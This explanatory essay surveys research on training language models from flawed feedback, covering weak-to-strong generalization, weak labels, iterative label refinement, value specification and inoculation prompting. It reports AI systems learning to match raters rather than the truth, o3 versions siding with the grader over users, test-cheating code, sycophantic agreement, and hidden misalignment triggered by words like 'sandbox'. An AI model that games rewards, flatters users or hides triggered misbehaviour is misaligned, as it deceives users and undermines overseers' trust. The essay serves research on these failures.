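Before it receives feedback, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about accuracy, tact and good summaries. Suppose it has 1,024 equally plausible hypotheses about what the raters want. Ten error-free comparisons, each ruling out half of the remaining hypotheses, are enough to single out one. The model can then apply that hypothesis to summaries the raters would have misjudged. This is consistent with the sceptics' information argument, which applies only to learners with no other source of information about what a person wants.

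But such a model can also represent the idea of "whatever the rater would say". Suppose the model assigns a 10% chance to a label contradicting whichever idea is right. When a rater overlooks a wrong date, her label has a probability of 0.1 if the goal is accuracy and 0.9 if the goal is to match her, so that one label multiplies the odds in favour of matching her by nine. Her correct labels fit both ideas equally well, so they never shift the odds back. Even if the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of accuracy, four such mistakes make matching her the more likely goal, since 9⁴ is 6,561. Collecting more labels then makes the problem worse, because they contain more mistakes for the model to learn.

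### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by putting a small language model in the place of the human rater. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. A much larger model, the student, then learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured success by

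share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its teacher would recover none of it.

Student models almost always outperformed the weaker teacher models whose labels they were trained on. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their teacher's performance and what they could achieve with correct labels. The researchers then added a training term that encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Those models are now very old, but the experiment showed that a student can learn the intended task without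 learning all of its teacher's mistakes.

The weakest results came from the task closest to RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training the student first to predict the text of the answers, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues could not explain why preferences were so much harder than the other tasks. The "correct" labels here were also human comparisons, so even recovering the whole gap would only have matched training on human feedback.

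When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. One would expect this if the student first learns the intended concept and then starts to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 points more, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

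Surprisingly, larger students also copied their teacher's mistakes less than smaller ones did, apparently because one language model's errors are hard for another to reproduce. Human errors may be much easier to reproduce, since models learn to predict human writing from the start. The students' ability to do the tasks may also have been unusually easy to elicit, because their training text included discussions of similar questions. Burns and colleagues raise both points as reasons why their results could overstate how well people can supervise stronger systems.

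### What later work has added

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. Results of this kind roughly assume that the student can represent the correct rule but not all of the teacher's mistakes. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have no guaranteed gain, because the two would never disagree. The paper therefore advises against training for too long on weak labels.

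*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that most theoretical work still concerns when student models outperform their teachers and by how much. Other work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), changes the method so that the student determines whether it needs the teacher's label. This makes sense only if the student can identify which questions it can already answer correctly.

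A reward model that is more accurate than its teacher on familiar data may have a smaller advantage on unfamiliar data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students with 8 billion parameters on labels from teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion. They trained each student on one set of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness, then tested it on other sets about the same quality, collected from different people in different ways. One student was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on the original set but only 0.52 points more accurate on another. Some students did worse than their teachers on unfamiliar sets.

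Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels overwrites a model's general knowledge with patterns specific to one dataset. Their method penalises the student when its internal representations of an answer move away from those it had before training. It gave the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, which fits the idea that the student already had much of the useful knowledge. However, one student trained this way was 2.61 points less accurate than its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

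The recovered share is also a poor measure in some of these tests. One method scored 1,537.5%, which can happen only when the teacher and the ceiling are almost equally accurate. If a small model trained on human preferences does nearly as well as a large one, the student has little gap to recover, and noise in the preferences may be the main limit.

### Weak labels and weak demonstrations

Two ICLR 2025 papers seem to disagree about how much unreliable labels matter. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) trained a model with only 125 million parameters on half of about 100,000 human comparisons, then had it label the other half. They used DPO to train larger models on those labels, and identical models on the human labels for the same pairs. The table gives the scores that a large reward model assigned to the outputs of both groups.

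| Task and size of student | Small model's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers, 1.3 billion parameters | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| Chat answers, 13 billion | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Reddit summaries, 1.3 billion | 3.29 | 2.71 |
| Reddit summaries, 13 billion | 4.42 | 4.17 |

GPT-4 rated chat answers from the two kinds of student about equally, so it is safer to say that the two sets of labels were equally useful than that the small model's were better. This was the case even though the small model agreed with the human label on only 60.6% of pairs. Averaging may partly explain the result, since the small model had learned from some 50,000 human comparisons and its labels may have contained fewer random errors than any individual rater's. Where the small model and the human label disagreed, the large reward model agreed with the small model 44.3% of the time.

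Another of their tests suggests that label quality may not have mattered much. Tao and Li trained one student only on pairs where the small model had contradicted the human rater. Its score still rose by 1.79 over an untrained student's, compared with 2.61 for a student trained on all the labels. They take this as a sign that the human labels were often wrong too. But every student learned to imitate the preferred answers before it learned from comparisons. Much of the rise could have come from this first stage, because either answer in a pair may be a reasonable example of how a chatbot replies.

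In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) measured the two stages separately. Small models supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons for mathematics problems, database queries and general instructions. Larger models that imitated the demonstrations outperformed the small models that wrote them. But training the larger models further on the unreliable comparisons, again with DPO, improved them little or not at all and sometimes made them worse.

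Ye and colleagues traced this to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weak penalty, the model over-optimised the faulty comparisons. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the model close to the starting model, which was full of copied mistakes. When they replaced the comparisons with perfectly reliable ones, DPO worked again.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a model on each. Each model then writes new answers for the half it has not seen, so it cannot simply repeat memorised mistakes. A rater compares each new answer with the original, and the better one goes into the training set. In the tests with models, each round replaced at most 15% of the answers. Finally, a fresh model trains on the revised set.

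Even a poor rater can improve the data this way. Suppose 50 of the new answers would correct a mistake and 50 would introduce one, and the rater is right 60% of the time. She accepts 30 corrections and 20 new mistakes, for a net gain of 10 correct answers. When Ye and colleagues replaced answers without asking a rater, performance got worse, so the gain depended on feedback.

Refinement beat DPO in all four tests with small models as teachers. It also did better with human teachers, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One hurried writer had described a "random forest" as a forest that is missing from maps. The model's version correctly defined it as a machine learning method, and a rater chose that version. The correct meaning came from the model's earlier training, and the rater only had to recognise the better answer.

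The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Tao and Li compared weak labels with human ones, whereas Ye and colleagues compared further training on weak labels with no further training. Weak and human labels could be equally useful even if neither adds much. Tao and Li's student models also began by imitating answers from a chat dataset, most of them probably passable, while Ye and colleagues' models had learned from demonstrations with many wrong answers, whose effects later training had to undo. Finally, a mathematics answer is right or wrong, whereas the reward model that scored the chat answers may reflect the same preferences as the labels it was meant to test.

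Ye and colleagues' result bears more directly on whether feedback can exceed its source. It suggests that feedback helps more when it is used to choose between a person's answer and one drawn from the model's own knowledge than when a model is trained directly to satisfy it. But they tested only DPO, and two rounds with people are too few to show how far the improvement would go. Raters already accepted fewer of the model's answers in the second round than in the first.

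### Knowing what people want

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued against Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that specifying human values may no longer be as hard as it once seemed, because models already know so much. In an old essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to get away from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. The wish didn't specify that she should survive unharmed, or countless other things. Barnett points out that GPT-4 generally does what people mean in such cases, though nobody has listed all those things for it.

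Barnett's argument is about specifying human values, which means having a function that people can consult about any outcome and could in principle give to another system as its goal. Understanding the values is not enough, because a system might understand them perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing. Barnett thinks GPT-4 was on its way to providing such a function, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes.

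MIRI's reply, as Barnett summarises it, is that getting an AI to care was always the hard part. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that most of the problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than choosing what to point it at. Barnett answers that MIRI used to present both parts as hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The first difficulty Soares named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett seems to be right about what MIRI used to say, though Barnett also says that what matters is whether the current arguments are right.

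A stronger reply is that a function as good as an ordinary person's judgement may be adequate for answering questions but still fail when a system optimises for it, as reward models often do. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, and points out that no ordinary person would make the genie's mistake. That seems right for an assistant that interprets a request and carries it out. It is less convincing for a system that searches millions of options for the one the function scores highest, since ordinary people have never had to judge most of them.

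Even with a perfect function, training might not make a model pursue what the function describes. The later versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested had read documents describing what users wanted, and still sided more with the grader. Knowing what people wanted made it possible to serve them, but also to distinguish their wishes from what earned reward.

Barnett's argument is strongest for ordinary omissions from a specification. Nobody now has to tell a summariser not to invent an engagement, because the model can infer that from its prior knowledge of summaries. Prior knowledge helps less with questions on which people disagree or are undecided, such as how much accuracy to give up for brevity.

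### Changing the instruction when the feedback is flawed

Developers can also use what a model already knows to keep it from learning the wrong lesson from bad feedback. When a reward or a set of examples encourages bad behaviour, they normally try to fix the feedback. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the instruction that accompanies the feedback.

Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programs that cheated by passing the one test shown in the request while failing others. If the request simply asks for a program, such examples teach the model to cheat whenever it writes code. The researchers therefore added an instruction to write code that works only on that test, and removed it after training. With the instruction, the same program does what was asked, so training on it should do less to change how the model handles ordinary requests.

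| Flaw in the training examples | Instruction added during training | Effect on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Programs pass only the visible test | Pass only that test | Less cheating; with two of four wordings, the model solved more problems than before training |
| Restaurant reviews that mention ambience always have high ratings | Rate such reviews higher | The best wording restored most of the lost accuracy |
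| The user's mathematics is always right, so the model always agrees | Assume the user is right | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly worse mathematics |
| Persuasive replies are also abusive | Write a mean reply | Four of five wordings reduced abuse more than a polite instruction at test time did |

Instructions that brought out the most bad behaviour before training generally gave the best protection afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. Developers can therefore compare wordings before training. This comparison failed for one model that had never learned to follow instructions. Small changes in wording could also matter. In the mathematics task, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

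These experiments used fixed examples. In the reinforcement learning version, called recontextualisation, the model answers the ordinary request, and training then treats those answers as answers to the changed request. Wichers and colleagues described this step but left testing it to later work.

The method still needs a written specification, but it has to describe only the flaw in the feedback rather than the whole goal, which may be much easier. A team that knows its raters like flattery can say so in a sentence, even if it could never fully describe a good answer. The method offers no obvious protection against flaws the team has not noticed, including errors that raters share without knowing it.

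The model may also retain the unwanted behaviour in a form that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil later misbehaved under some harmless instructions too. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that marks the flawed training with an invented term associated with quarantine. On familiar questions, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt. It rose to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation and 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox. Programmers routinely run software in sandboxes, so a user could trigger the unwanted behaviour accidentally.
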